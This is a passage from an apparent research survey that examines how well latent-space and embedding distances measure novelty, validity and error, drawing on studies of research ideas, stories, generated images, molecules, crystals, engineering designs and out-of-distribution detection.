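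A further comparison measured novelty against the public human solutions to each task. For each solution being scored, an embedding search found the closest public ones, and GPT-5 rated the difference from 0 to 4. Among medal-winning solutions that people submitted after the competitions, gold averaged 0.744 and bronze 0.293, so the better solutions in this group were also more novel. Agents running GPT-5 averaged 1.423, but only 21.25% of their runs reached medal level. Coherent solutions written for a different competition scored highest, at 2.39.

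### Expert ratings of research ideas

Experts who judge a research idea can't read everything that counts as old, as the annotators of those episodes could, because the reference set is a whole literature. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 93 ideas that experts had rated for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. As a baseline, they scored each idea by its cosine distance to the most similar of 259,340 papers on AI, which is a nearest-neighbour distance in a separate model's embedding space. The Pearson correlation between this distance and the expert scores was 0.333 with SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, 0.287 with the general-purpose encoder E5, and 0.157 with SciNCL, which learns from citation links. By the same rough conversion as before, the distances would agree with the experts about which idea is more novel in 61%, 59% and 55% of random pairs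 of ideas, compared with 50% for guessing.

With only 93 ideas, the three results do not prove that the encoder matters. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.14 to 0.50 for SPECTER2 and −0.05 to 0.35 for SciNCL. The results do support the conclusion that plain distance to the closest paper predicts expert opinion only weakly. Liu and colleagues' own method splits an idea into a graph of claims and compares each claim with the problems, methods or findings of earlier papers, using a separate encoder for each. It reached 0.370, and GPT-5.2, asked to rate the ideas directly, reached 0.425.

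The result is weak partly because the experts disagreed with one another. Two experts who rated the same idea gave the same score only 19.6% of the time and differed by 1.80 points on average, and alpha was 0.258. Liu and colleagues argue that 0.370 is close to the practical maximum, since a method can't be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with one another.

That is too generous. The correlations are with averaged scores, and random differences between experts partly cancel in an average. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rating, and $k$ experts rate each idea with independent errors, a perfect measure of novelty would correlate with their average at

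$$\sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.258$, this gives 0.51 for one expert, 0.64 for two and 0.71 for three. Dividing 0.333 by 0.71 to correct for the noise in three ratings gives about 0.47. So disagreement between raters makes distance look worse than it is, but doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

The correction also assumes that each idea has one true level of novelty, which experts estimate with random error. If experts disagree because they have read different things, their disagreement isn't error, and no single score could match all their judgements.

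### A check by one labeller

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, use a far larger reference set, the entire pretraining corpus of a language model. This is possible because they study SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public corpora. They define a text's novelty as its smallest cosine distance to anything in the corpus. To estimate this, they first run a fast search for 100 candidate passages, then use a more precise model to compare the text with these passages in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. They divide the similarity by the median similarity for human writing from outside the corpus, because raw values shift with length and subject. A result of 1 means the model's text resembles the corpus about as much as new human text does.

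To check the metric, one labeller judged 149 pairs of responses and agreed with it on 124 of them (83.22%). Sampling error alone gives a range of about 76% to 88%, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance if each judgement was a choice between two answers.

It is much harder to say how good the metric is. For a random sample of pairs, 83% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.86, which is higher than GPT-5's correlation on the agents' episodes. But 83% would be easier to reach if the pairs had large differences, so the figure isn't comparable with the correlations above. With a single labeller, we also can't tell whether the 25 disagreements were errors in the metric, slips by the labeller or matters of taste. Nobody has read a whole pretraining corpus, so a person can judge whether two passages are alike but not whether the search missed a closer one. The check makes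 it plausible that the metric's order isn't arbitrary, but showing more would require several raters and a known method of choosing pairs.

### Style, wording and content

Davydov and colleagues prefer embeddings to word overlap because they want a paraphrase of the training data to count as reuse. Embeddings serve this purpose only if they depend more on content than on wording. *GENIE* (2026) tests this with short stories. Language models rewrote 100 stories, changing one feature at a time, such as the plot or the setting, and trying to keep everything else the same. They also paraphrased each story without changing any feature.

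For each version, the study computed the average cosine distance to 3,404 stories by 21 language models. With embeddings of length one, this average depends on those stories only through their centroid, so it is closely related to centroid distance. The study compares this average with its own measure, also called GENIE. For that measure, a language model answers questions about each story, such as where it takes place, and the answers are compared with those for the other stories. The table shows how far each change moved the two scores, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

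| What changed | Cosine distance | GENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Style | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Perspective | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Characters | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Plot | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Wording only (paraphrase) | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Changing a story's plot barely affected its cosine distance, which averaged 0.34 both before and after the change. Changing its style had three times the effect. The effect of paraphrasing on cosine distance was negligible according to a statistical test, but the effects of a new plot and a new social atmosphere were even smaller when measured in standard deviations. Ranking stories by this distance would mostly reward unusual settings and prose.

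The experiment shows what affects the distance, but not whether people agree with GENIE about novelty. Human annotators checked parts of the method, such as whether two answers were similar (alpha was 0.59 over 3,000 pairs), but nobody rated the overall novelty of the stories. The edits also didn't fully isolate individual features, since changing plot, social atmosphere or perspective tended to alter others.

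Unfamiliar wording can also mislead a more elaborate method. One idea in Liu and colleagues' data applied probabilistic opinion pooling, "inspired by social choice theory", to question answering. This is an old technique that statisticians call linear opinion pooling. The search didn't match the two names, found no close precedent for the technique and gave the idea a novelty score of 9.79, compared with the experts' average of 5.67.

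One remedy is to remove differences in style before measuring. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* compares agents with human competitors by first having a language model summarise both sides' code in the same way, so that coding habits have less influence on the embeddings. The comparison then depends on which differences the summaries keep.

### Images that people call novel or creative

In 2020, Das and colleagues compared several distance scores with human labels, using a VAE with a modified decoder. Their "creative decoder" takes a latent vector sampled from the prior as usual, then switches on a few rarely active neurons partway through decoding. The vector's distance from the centre doesn't reflect how these neurons change the image, so to score the image in latent space, one has to encode it after decoding.

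Nine annotators labelled about 500 images per dataset as "not novel or creative", "novel but not creative", "creative" or "inconclusive". The images came from the altered decoder, from ordinary decoding and from decoders with random disturbances. Das and colleagues accepted a label if at least three annotators chose it. This is a weak requirement, because if all nine annotators labelled an image, at least one of the four labels must have received three votes. The "consensus" label could then be one that six of them did not choose.

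The two scores below are averages over the images with each label. The latent score divides an image's distance to its five nearest training items by those items' distances to their own neighbours. Reconstruction distance is the difference between an image and the closest image the VAE can produce.

| Training data | Latent score, not novel | Latent score, novel but not creative | Reconstruction, not novel | Reconstruction, novel but not creative |
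|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.100 | 1.291 | 3.084 | 5.486 |
| Fashion items | 1.224 | 1.367 | 3.667 | 5.751 |
| Both together | 1.263 | 1.516 | 3.284 | 5.207 |

Images that people called novel scored higher than ordinary ones on both measures in all three datasets. On a third score, from a classifier trained to recognise ordinary latent vectors, the novel images were less typical than the ordinary ones for digits and the combined data, but more typical for fashion items.

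Distance was much less useful for predicting which images people found creative. On the combined data, the creative decoder's images had an average reconstruction distance of 4.91, compared with 1.97 for a decoder with added random noise. Annotators called similar shares of the two sets creative (26% and 25%), but they called 54% of the creative decoder's images novel but not creative, compared with 22% of the noisy decoder's. On the fashion data, the best single score predicted whether an image was creative with 60.7% accuracy, and a combination of scores reached 71.0%.

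In older design research, Brown and Mueller compared metrics of design diversity with human assessments. But diversity is a property of a whole set of designs, so a metric could match people's sense of how varied a set is without identifying its most novel member.

### Distance within a single answer

In the Divergent Association Task, a psychological test, a person tries to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average cosine distance between the nouns' embeddings, calculated without a centroid or reference set. Researchers now also give the test to language models, and *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the scores of 55 models predict how well they do at creative work.

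Most of the benchmarks that Schapiro and colleagues used for creative work are scored by language models or formulas. The exception is the creative-writing ranking of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. The word test correlated with this ranking at 0.49. Since more capable models might do well at both, the researchers also subtracted the part of each model's ranking that could be predicted from its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation with what remained was 0.39. So the distance between words helps predict which models produce writing that people like, beyond what general ability predicts. But users vote for the response they prefer, which need not be the more novel one.

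A model's score on the test did not significantly predict how much its answers to the same prompt varied. GPT-5.4, which had the highest score, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Its words are far apart within each answer but not new compared with its earlier answers. In five pairs of models, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of distinct words over 40 answers from 296 to 97. A simple program that keeps adding the most distant word scores 94.1, well above the averages for people (78.4) and language models (81.1).

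No test in this family significantly predicted the quality of scientific ideas once general ability was controlled for. But the analysis covered only 20 to 22 models, so it could not detect correlations weaker than about 0.56. A shorter ICML 2026 workshop version with the same title, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, also reports that none of the tests predicts scientific ideation well.

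The evidence is indirect even for people. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the word test and the Alternative Uses Test, which correlates with self-reported creative achievement at only about 0.17 to 0.22.

### Novelty relative to an observer's expectations

According to *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (Cintas, Das and colleagues, 2022), Grace and Maher argue that novelty should be judged relative to what observers expect, and not solely by distance in a generator's latent space.

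People's expectations can be much more specific than an average. Someone who has heard four lines of a limerick expects the fifth to rhyme with the first and notices at once if it doesn't, but an embedding might well place the poem among other limericks. A bus timetable from an unfamiliar town may be unlike every text in a collection and still surprise nobody. A poem's distance from a given centroid is also the same for every reader, even though the poem can startle one and bore another.

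A defender of the distance measure can reply that it measures novelty relative to the model's training data, not relative to what a person knows. On this view, a low correlation with human ratings does not count against the measure.

The reply is consistent, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that people will find distant outputs more novel. It also fits a generator's own latent space better than most studies of text, where a separate model supplies the embeddings. The probabilities a generator gives to possible outputs can also be seen as its expectations, and a distant output can still be highly probable. For example, "quasar" is far from the other words in GPT-5.4's answers, but it is almost completely predictable for GPT-5.4.

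Two of the results above bear on the dispute, and they favour different sides. The annotators of the agents' episodes judged novelty for the maker and could see the maker's whole history. They largely agreed with one another, and centroid distance correlated with their ratings at 0.589. This is roughly what the defender would predict, although GPT-5 did better with the same history, so the embeddings must have left out something that matters. The experts who rated research ideas relied on their own knowledge of the field. They disagreed widely, and distance to the closest paper correlated with their average rating at no more than 0.333, which is what one would expect from Grace and Maher's account. But the two studies also differ in subject, raters and encoder, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

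A small experiment by Cintas and colleagues comes closer to showing the effect of expectations. They selected images that produced unusual patterns of activity inside ArtGAN, a generator trained on paintings, and showed them to ten volunteers next to an ordinary ArtGAN image. On average, the volunteers judged 78% of the selected images creative. Cintas and colleagues give no figure for images the method didn't select, so we can't tell whether 78% is high or low.

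The reasons volunteers gave are more informative. The volunteers tended to call an image creative when it changed one property of the ordinary image, such as its colours or structure. They rejected images that were too similar to the ordinary one, were blurred, or had lost all connection with it. The ordinary image seems to have set an expectation, and departing from it helped an image only while the link was still visible. A score that always rises with distance cannot reproduce this pattern.

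None of these studies collected the data needed to tell whether raters disagree because they have seen different works. A proper test would record which works each rater already knows. If distance to a rater's own reference set predicted that person's ratings much better than distance to a shared set, then much of the disagreement between raters would come from what they have seen, and distance could still be a fair measure of novelty for each of them. If it didn't, the problem would be with the distance measure itself.

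## Tests of whether distant outputs are valid and useful

It is often easier to test whether an output works than whether people find it novel. A chemistry program can reject a molecule in which a carbon atom has five bonds, and a simulation can calculate how far a bicycle frame bends under a load. Chemists also have a strong reason to look beyond known examples. *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of substances ever synthesised at about $10^8$, and the number of potential drug-like molecules at between $10^{23}$ and $10^{60}$.

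### Searching for molecules in latent space

Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a VAE on 250,000 drug-like molecules from ZINC, a database of chemical compounds. The VAE reads and writes molecules as SMILES strings, a text notation in which "C" stands for methane and "c1ccccc1" for benzene, and it represents each molecule by 196 numbers. A search for molecules with a desired property then has four steps:

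1. Encode molecules whose property is known.
2. Fit a model that predicts the property from the latent vector.
3. Move a latent vector to where the model predicts a better value.
4. Decode the vector and check the resulting molecule.

In one test, the goal was to find molecules that were both drug-like and easy to synthesise. The search started from molecules in the bottom tenth of the data on a measure of both qualities, and it consistently found better molecules than a random search or a genetic algorithm did.

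Problems begin in step 3, because the property model has learned only from regions that contain molecules. Its predictions elsewhere are guesses, and an optimiser tends to select points where those guesses are too high. The decoder has also had little or no training outside those regions, and small errors can make a SMILES string invalid. For example, a string that opens a ring and never closes it describes no molecule. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues warn that a latent space may contain large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings. The share of valid strings their decoders produced ranged from 70% to less than 1%, depending on factors such as the number of atoms and the density of the training data.

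Bayesian optimisation, a common way to carry out step 3, adds a further push outward. It treats the property $f(z)$ as uncertain and picks the point with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(z) - \eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the value to beat. Suppose $\eta$ is 6 and the model predicts 5 at two points. Close to the data, where the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected improvement is about 0.004. Far from the data, with a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.40. The distant point is over 90 times as attractive even though its predicted value is the same. This is a sensible way to explore if every point stands for a real molecule, but in a latent space many don't.

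So many molecules are possible that new ones are common even in ordinary parts of the latent space, and a search doesn't have to go far to find them. When Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues decoded random points in the latent space, only 4.5% of the 8,728 resulting molecules were among the 17 million compounds from which they had drawn the training set. On average, the decoded molecules were about as easy to synthesise as the training molecules.

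Molecules farther from ibuprofen in latent space were less like it. Once the distance approached the average distance between training molecules, they looked like random draws from the training set, so a molecule far from ibuprofen was usually an ordinary molecule of another kind.

### Keeping the search where the decoder works

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether distance from the training data explains why some latent points decode to invalid molecules. They took the latent vectors of training molecules, changed the values by about 1%, 10% or 50% with random noise, and decoded each point 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell noticeably as the points moved away from the data. It was lowest for points chosen by Bayesian optimisation, and they inferred from this, without measuring the distance, that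 those points probably lay furthest from the data.

The decoder also produced a lot of methane from points far from the data. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato suggest that this is because methane's SMILES string is just "C", by far the most common character. Methane is a valid molecule but useless as a drug. A novelty score based on the latent vector that produced it would be high, even though methane is one of the best-known molecules.

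To fix this, they multiplied the expected improvement by the probability that a point decodes properly. They estimated this probability with a neural network, using training molecules that decoded well as positive examples and drawing negative examples from random points in the latent space. With this constraint, more than 80% of the points the search visited produced "drug-like" molecules, compared with less than 5% without it.

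The improvement is smaller than it looks. "Drug-like" only meant a valid SMILES string longer than about five characters, and the constrained search may have found some molecules repeatedly. It produced more unique new molecules than the unconstrained search, but not by a large margin. The quality of the new molecules is more informative. This table gives the percentile of their average score within the training data, so 50 would be as good as a typical training molecule:

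| Objective | Unconstrained search | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|
| logP (preference for oil over water), with penalties | 36 ± 14 | 92 ± 4 |
| Drug-likeness, with penalties | 14 ± 3 | 72 ± 10 |
| Drug-likeness alone | 11 ± 2 | 79 ± 4 |

New molecules from the constrained search were better than most of the training data, at least by these formulas. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato note that maximising logP makes little chemical sense and that they used it only for comparison with other work. The experiment shows that a search does better when it avoids places where the decoder fails. It doesn't show which distance is best, because the two searches differed in more than how far they went.

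A later method, TrustMol, deals with the other half of the problem, which is the property model. *Trustworthy Inverse Molecular Design via Alignment with Molecular Dynamics* describes how it trains $N$ neural networks $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_N$ to predict the same properties from a latent vector and measures how much they disagree:

$$U(z) = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Phi_j(z)^2 - \bar\Phi(z)^2,$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is their average prediction. The search then favours latents with a low $U$, on the grounds that these are new without being completely different from the training latents. So TrustMol still restricts the search to familiar regions, as the constrained method did. Agreement between networks is no proof of accuracy, however. If two networks predict 4 and 6, $U$ is 1, and if both predict 5 it is 0, even when the true value is 9.

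### Distance as an estimate of a chemistry model's error

In 2019, Janet and colleagues proposed using a molecule's distance from the training data as a warning sign, measured in the latent space of the model that predicts its properties rather than of a model that generates molecules. This method needs only one network. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification in deep learning-based QSAR regression* explains that a network trained to predict toxicity, for example, learns to amplify the features that matter for toxicity and suppress the rest, so two molecules that are close in its latent space should be similar in those features. The older approach compares general-purpose fingerprints, which list the chemical fragments in each molecule, and takes the distance to the nearest training molecule.

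An input's unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of the model's error, though. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* compares several uncertainty estimates for models of solubility. A score based on how densely the training data surround a molecule's fingerprint had a correlation of 0.965 with whether the molecule was out-of-distribution, but only 0.12 to 0.15 with the size of the prediction error, depending on the model. The other estimates also predicted error poorly, with correlations of at most 0.38. The density score used fingerprints, so a score computed in a predictor's own latent space might do better.

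Latent distance also isn't measured in units of error. To turn a distance of 7 into an expected error in solubility, someone has to compare distances and errors on molecules whose solubility is known. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* treats such calibration as a major direction of research, along with ensembles of models. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* that it isn't currently realistic to expect one model to have the same low error across all of chemical space, so some estimate of expected error is hard to avoid.

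Even a perfect estimate of the size of a prediction's error would not show how good the output is, because the prediction could be too high or too low. In the expected improvement example, the point close to the data has about a 2% chance of beating the target of 6, and the distant point has about a 31% chance but is also much more likely to be terrible. A chemist who can make only one molecule and needs a reasonable result should choose the nearby one, while a chemist who can make a hundred and needs one outstanding result may prefer the distant ones. Avoiding uncertainty, as TrustMol does, and favoring it, as expected improvement does, can therefore both be reasonable.

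### A combined score for new materials

Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, propose a single score for the quality and novelty of a set of generated crystals. A neural network, separate from the generators, turns every crystal into an embedding of 32 numbers. It has learned to give a crystal the same embedding when someone rotates it, shifts it or describes it with a larger repeating unit. The method then pairs the generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Each pair at distance $x$ adds a penalty

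$$\omega(x) = \begin{cases} M(\tau - x) & \text{if } x < \tau,\\ x - \tau & \text{if } x \ge \tau, \end{cases}$$

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $M = 5$, for instance, an exact copy costs 1, a crystal at distance 0.2 costs nothing, and one at distance 1.2 costs 1 again.

Hagemann and colleagues call the penalty below $\tau$ memorisation and the penalty above it quality. They set $\tau$ using a rule of thumb that an item is a copy if it is at least three times closer to its nearest training item than to the second nearest. The pairing also detects generators that repeatedly produce the same few crystals, because the surplus crystals get distant partners. The two penalties add up to one number, whereas the graph method has separate conditions for novelty and reliability.

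When Hagemann and colleagues scored 10,000 crystals from each of six generators, the novelty part contributed much less than the quality part. They explain that a generator is very unlikely to reproduce a training crystal exactly. The novelty part only penalises near-copies, and a crystal that clears $\tau$ gets no credit for being more novel, so its small contribution doesn't show that novelty matters little for materials.

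The formula's quality term is also based on distance from the training data. Beyond $\tau$, a crystal's quality score gets worse the further it is from that data. One test gives a reason to doubt that greater distance means lower quality. Hagemann and colleagues used five sets of crystals in which more and more atoms of known materials had been replaced with chemically similar ones, and kept only crystals that quantum-mechanical calculations predicted to be stable. The quality penalty still rose slightly as more atoms were replaced. The crystals with more replacements may be less realistic in other ways, and Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure stability directly.

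The comparison of generators has a similar problem. CDVAE came last here, although it ranked first for novelty under five of Negishi and colleagues' six crystal distances. Its crystals are far from the training data, which raises its novelty under those distances but lowers its quality score here. ADiT did best, and even beat a set of real crystals held out from training. Hagemann and colleagues suspect that it produces near-copies of training crystals, which the formula hardly penalises.

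They also tested the score on real crystals that they had deliberately damaged. Shearing the crystal lattice and replacing atoms at random both made the score worse, as they should. But a small amount of noise in the atoms' positions slightly improved the score at first, because the damage counted as novelty and reduced the memorisation penalty by more than it increased the quality penalty.

### Engineering designs far from the data

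The two nearly identical bicycle frames whose deflections differ by more than a factor of 100 show how little a small distance can guarantee. Any promise that similar designs perform similarly has the form

$$|f(z) - f(z')| \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the deflection and $L$ limits how quickly it can change. To cover these two frames, $L$ has to be enormous. The inequality then allows almost any difference between any other two frames. A rule that knows about breaks in the geometry would catch the bad frame at once.

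Regenwetter and colleagues also report a case where the frames furthest from the data were the best. They used about 4,000 valid frames and 300 invalid ones, each described by 37 variables, and set ten structural targets, such as limits on weight and deflection. An ordinary GAN, which learned only to imitate valid frames, matched the data most closely but scored worst on every performance measure. Another GAN, trained to meet the targets and avoid frames like the invalid ones, generated many designs well away from the data. It scored best on every performance measure and satisfied the constraints far more often. Moving away from the training data therefore doesn't have to reduce validity or performance if something steers the generator toward good designs. The study can't show that distance itself helped, because the two GANs had different training objectives.

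In their other case study, error increased with distance. A diffusion model places material so that a structure resists a given load. The reference for each problem is a single design produced by SIMP, a reliable but slow optimisation method. One version of the model is given accurate stresses in the material, and the other is given a quick estimate of them.

| Measure | Accurate stresses | Estimated stresses |
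|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differ from SIMP's design | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Median error in flexibility, relative to SIMP's design | 1.99% | 9.61% |
| Designs with disconnected material | 6.60% | 8.97% |

The simplest explanation is that worse information makes designs both more unusual and more often wrong. Yet in one problem that Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate, the version with estimated stresses produced the lightest and stiffest design, so a set of outputs can be worse on average and still contain the best one. The researchers argue that unusual designs are useful starting points because SIMP can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

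### Withholding whole classes

The tests above need a way to calculate how good a design is. In *Out-of-class novelty generation*, Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı (2016) avoided this by hiding a category of meaningful items from the generators and checking whether any generator produced it anyway. They trained nearly 1,000 autoencoders and GANs with different settings on handwritten digits, kept letters as the hidden category, and generated 1,000 images from each model.

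The purpose was to find out which metrics pick good generators of novelty. For each metric, Cherti and colleagues took the ten best autoencoders and the ten best GANs and judged by eye whether each model produced letters, digits or bad images:

| Metric | Letters | Digits | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images confidently classified as letters | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Average probability of the likeliest letter | 15 | 0 | 5 |
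| Confidence and variety under a classifier that knows only letters | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Closeness to real letters | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Closeness to real digits | 0 | 17 | 3 |

The first two metrics, which also reward variety, were the best at finding letters. They use a classifier trained on both digits and letters, so it can label a digit as a digit. The classifier trained only on letters often labelled other images as letters, and it mistook many 6s for b's.

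Of the metrics here, the two closeness metrics are the most similar to a distance score. They are computed by fitting a density to a model's outputs and measuring how probable real letters or digits are under it. Even when the comparison was with real letters, most of the models selected made digits. Cherti and colleagues think this is because the models that produced letters also produced messier images, and a clean digit is closer to a real letter than a messy letter is. Distance from the training data would be even less informative, because it is measured without any examples of the items one hopes to find.

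Success in this test was also modest. Most images, even from one of the best models, were neither digits nor letters, and the human judgements were based on each model's most letter-like images. The test also requires valid new outputs to be specified in advance, so a well-formed symbol from no known alphabet would count as a failure, even though it might be more original than a letter. None of the metrics was a latent distance, but centroid distance would be easy to add. One could encode the outputs and check whether the recognisable letters lie further from the digits' centroid than the digits do, and whether the bad images lie further out still.

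### When new combinations can be reliable

Letters are a new class, and nothing about the digits guarantees that a model can produce them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, ask when such a guarantee is possible. Their framework, SEDGE, distinguishes an item's features from the specifications it has to meet. One of their examples is a picture of a peacock eating ice cream, for a model that has seen peacocks and has seen animals eating ice cream, but never both together. They identify three conditions:

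- Once the features are fixed, whether an item meets one specification doesn't depend on whether it meets another.
- Every individual specification already occurs in the training data, so only the combination is new.
- Few features matter to more than one specification.

If the specifications share no features, the training data determine the full distribution of the new items. For a peacock eating ice cream, one could take the features relevant to "peacock" from examples of peacocks and those relevant to "eating ice cream" from examples of eating ice cream. But some features, such as the beak, are relevant to both. With shared features, the distribution cannot in general be recovered, because it depends on cases missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can still construct an item with nonzero probability under the new combination, provided that some value of the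 shared feature occurs with each specification separately. This guarantee is much weaker, because the probability could be as low as one in a billion.

These conditions concern which features go together, and centroid distance can't measure that. Suppose the training items have two features and lie at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the centroid is at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The new combination $(1,1)$ and the point $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ are both about 0.94 from the centroid. The combination uses only values that appear in the data, but the other point uses negative values, which the data give no way to interpret.

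On artificial data with a withheld combination, the version of the method that used all the structure matched the true withheld items better than versions that ignored the sparse links or the independence of the specifications. For images, Zhang and colleagues show examples in which their 1.6-billion-parameter model follows unusual prompts better than a 20-billion-parameter model and about as well as GPT-5.2. They caution that the method may fail when its assumptions don't hold. "Reliable" here means only that an item meets its specifications, so a dull picture of a peacock eating ice cream would count as reliable.

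### Decline, peak or direction

The noise experiment by Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato is the clearest evidence that validity falls with distance. But it added noise in random directions, which are unlikely to lead to useful outputs in a 56-dimensional latent space. Validity could fall much more slowly, or not at all over the relevant range, if a search chose its direction carefully.

A falling validity rate is also compatible with a peak in value. Suppose a valid molecule is worth more the further out it is, in proportion to its distance $d$, and the chance that it is valid falls as $e^{-d/\ell}$. The expected value of an attempt is then proportional to

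$$d\,e^{-d/\ell},$$

which rises until $d = \ell$ and falls afterwards. If the chance of validity halves with every unit of distance, the peak is at about 1.4 units. In a direction where it halves only every five units, the peak is at about 7.2. There would then be a best distance in each direction, but no single best distance for the whole space. The assumption that distant molecules are worth more when they work is the doubtful part, and none of the molecular studies tested it.

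Value may rise and fall more than once as distance increases. Regenwetter and colleagues built a two-dimensional test problem from concentric rings, in which someone moving outward would pass from valid designs to invalid ones and then to valid ones again. They also scored outputs by their distance from known invalid designs, which seems a more direct measure of safety. A GAN and a VAE had almost the same average distance, 0.173 and 0.170, although 83% of the GAN's outputs were valid and only 71% of the VAE's.

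To separate the effects of distance and direction, an experiment would have to decode outputs at the same series of distances along many directions from the training centroid, some random and some chosen using a property model. Checking validity and performance separately at each distance would then show whether each changes with distance in the same way along every direction.

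## Distance as a sign of error

Engineers who monitor machine-learning systems treat a large latent distance as a sign of possible error. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will mislabel a photograph of a lorry, because "cat" and "dog" are its only labels. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the result. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. This can be the same score that other researchers use to measure novelty.

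### What reconstruction error misses

Many detectors use an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead of a distance. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary items should be bad at compressing anything else, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found that this method sometimes fails badly. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 0s, and it reconstructed some images of other digits better than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set.

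Suppose all the training items lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, with mean 0, and an autoencoder with a single latent number stores the horizontal coordinate and discards the vertical one. It reconstructs $(10,0)$ perfectly, although that point is at least ten times as far from the centroid as any training item. It reconstructs $(0,3)$ as $(0,0)$, an error of 3, although that point's latent value equals the training mean. Latent distance therefore flags only $(10,0)$ as novel, while reconstruction error flags only $(0,3)$.

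Denouden and colleagues therefore added the two together:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \alpha\, d_M(E(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x),$$

where $E(x)$ is the encoded item, $\ell(x)$ is its reconstruction error, and $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the encoded training data. Apart from the rescaling for spread, this is distance from the training centroid, which few studies use. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make both terms vary by about the same amount across ordinary images.

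They trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and tested whether it could detect the other nine. Adding the distance raised the AUC (the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one) for eight of the ten digits, and the average rose from 0.917 to 0.928. The largest gains and the two losses were:

| Familiar digit | Latent dimensions | Reconstruction error alone | With distance added |
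|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |

The comparison slightly favors reconstruction error alone over the combined score, because it uses the latent size at which reconstruction error alone did best, which for the digit 5 was only two dimensions. With 2 as the familiar digit, adding distance also lowered performance in two dimensions (0.872 to 0.820) but raised it in 64 (0.696 to 0.937), so the loss on 5 may be due more to the size of the latent space than to the digit.

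The distance also worked poorly in very large latent spaces. With 0 as the familiar digit and 512 latent dimensions, adding the distance lowered the AUC from 0.848 to 0.773. A latent space that large probably has many directions with little variance, which Mahalanobis distance weights heavily.

These conditions were also close to ideal for a single centre, since each autoencoder learned only one kind of item. In the *q-Space* study, where the VAEs learned nine digits at once, a score close to distance from the prior's mean did worse than chance. The two scores differ in several ways, so the number of classes may not be the cause of the poor result. Denouden and colleagues left training on several classes to future work.

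### An alarm for generated images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tri-Space Tension*, measured similar distances during image generation. They studied text-to-image diffusion models whose pictures depart from the prompt, for instance by showing a cat instead of a puppy. For each prompt, they recorded the latents of ten faithful images at every denoising step, then measured the Mahalanobis distance between this group and the latents of failed images. Of 600 failures, 78.3% deviated by more than three standard deviations.

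How useful that alarm is depends on how many faithful images would also trigger it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images are failures and the alarm catches 78.3% of them, or 39. If it also went off for 10% of the 950 faithful images, there would be 95 false alarms, and only 29% of all alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate should be measured on faithful images that were not among the ten, because ten points cover very little of a high-dimensional space and another faithful image could easily fall outside the region they cover.

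This kind of alarm measures distance from the prompt's centre, not from the training centroid. If someone asks for a puppy, an ordinary picture of a cat is a failure, but it may well lie close to the training centroid. So even if the alarm detected errors perfectly, it would not show that outputs far from the training data tend to be wrong.

### Impossible outputs between real ones

Some errors appear in the gaps between groups of real data, as Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They define a hallucination as an output in

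$$H_\epsilon = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\},$$

where $q$ is the density of the real data and $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. Nothing in this definition refers to truth or usefulness. A brilliant design of a kind that the real data never contain would be a hallucination too.

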